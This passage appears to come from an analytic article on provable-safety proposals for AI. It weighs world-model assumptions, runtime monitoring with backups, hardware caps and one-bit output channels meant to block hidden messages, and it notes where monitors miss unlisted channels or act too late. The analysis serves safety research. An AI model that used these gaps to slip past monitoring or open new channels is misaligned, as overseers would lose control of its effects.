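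Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects proofs merely because they rest on assumptions. Threat modelling, for example, also misses any threat that nobody listed. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a small-gain guarantee depends entirely on one number for how strongly the world responds. If nobody can measure that number, a formal proof may give people more confidence than the evidence supports.

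Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need accurate predictions to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably. This argument establishes less than a safety proof needs, because an AI could cause harm with accurate predictions about one plan, whereas a verifier needs a bound that holds for every plan the AI might choose. The AI's own model may also be impossible for people to read.

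Historical evidence partly supports both sides. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. However, bridges don't change their behaviour in response to the engineer's calculations. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software of NASA's Perseverance Mars rover, but that proof covered errors in the program, not the descent to the surface.

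The two sides are closer on narrow applications than their general statements suggest. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues aim for something narrower, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a machine accepts only sequences on an approved list doesn't require a model of the human body, though biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the proof doesn't cover that decision. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

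### What monitoring and narrow channels can restore

The table lists the main repairs, the condition that each can restore, and what it still depends on.

| Repair | What it can restore | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among successive models | Convergence of retraining without a finite gain | An acceptable final state |
| Trading halts and short horizons | A bounded response when the omitted part is unstable | Halts that act faster than the growth |
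| Weaker optimization | A bound that holds for the chosen plans | An AI that follows the selection rule |
| Runtime monitoring with a backup | Detection of a false bound | Enough time to act before lasting harm |
| Physical limits and narrow channels | Finite effects and a short list of channels | Nobody opening another channel |
| Conservative specifications | Harmless effects within the bound | An AI that remains useful |

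Runtime monitoring, which amounts to model invalidation while the AI is running, can reveal that the bound is false for the inputs the AI is choosing. The AI then has to stop or hand over to a backup, and the error can grow a lot before it does. If the omitted response makes the error grow by 5% per round, a five-round delay increases it by 28%, but if the error triples each round, the same delay multiplies it by 243.

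A developer can set the alarm to go off while the backup can still recover, which requires knowing the point of no return. An engineer can calculate that point for an unstable aircraft, but nobody knows where it lies for a bank run or a loss of public trust. Monitoring also covers only the signals it measures, so it offers little protection against effects through channels that nobody listed.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that verification should continuously calibrate the world model against reality. If a change in traffic pushes a delivery robot's safety margin below a threshold, for example, the verifier can reject risky updates, collect more data or steer the robot's exploration towards critical situations. This could keep a bound accurate as the environment changes. But when the environment contains people, exploring critical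 situations means experimenting on those people, and some of the most important bounds concern events that nobody should provoke.

Narrowing the channels between an AI and its environment leaves less to bound. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes safety limits that hardware enforces regardless of the software's state. One example would be a breaker that caps the grid AI's orders at 100 MW. The cap would hold even if the battery owners responded much more strongly than expected, but the orders might then stay at 100 MW instead of returning to normal.

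Another kind of limit restricts how much information an AI can send. If an AI may only submit a solution together with a proof that the solution is correct and unique, it can only submit that solution or stay silent. This choice conveys one bit, which leaves almost no room for hidden messages. But one bit can still have a large effect if, for example, it opens a dam, so there also has to be a limit on what people connect to the output.

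Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such limits would last. Once a company releases an AI that only answers questions, someone will ask it what a robot should do next and feed the answers to the robot in a loop. The hardware limits and the proofs about the AI's own output would still hold, but the robot would be a new channel that isn't in the developer's diagram.
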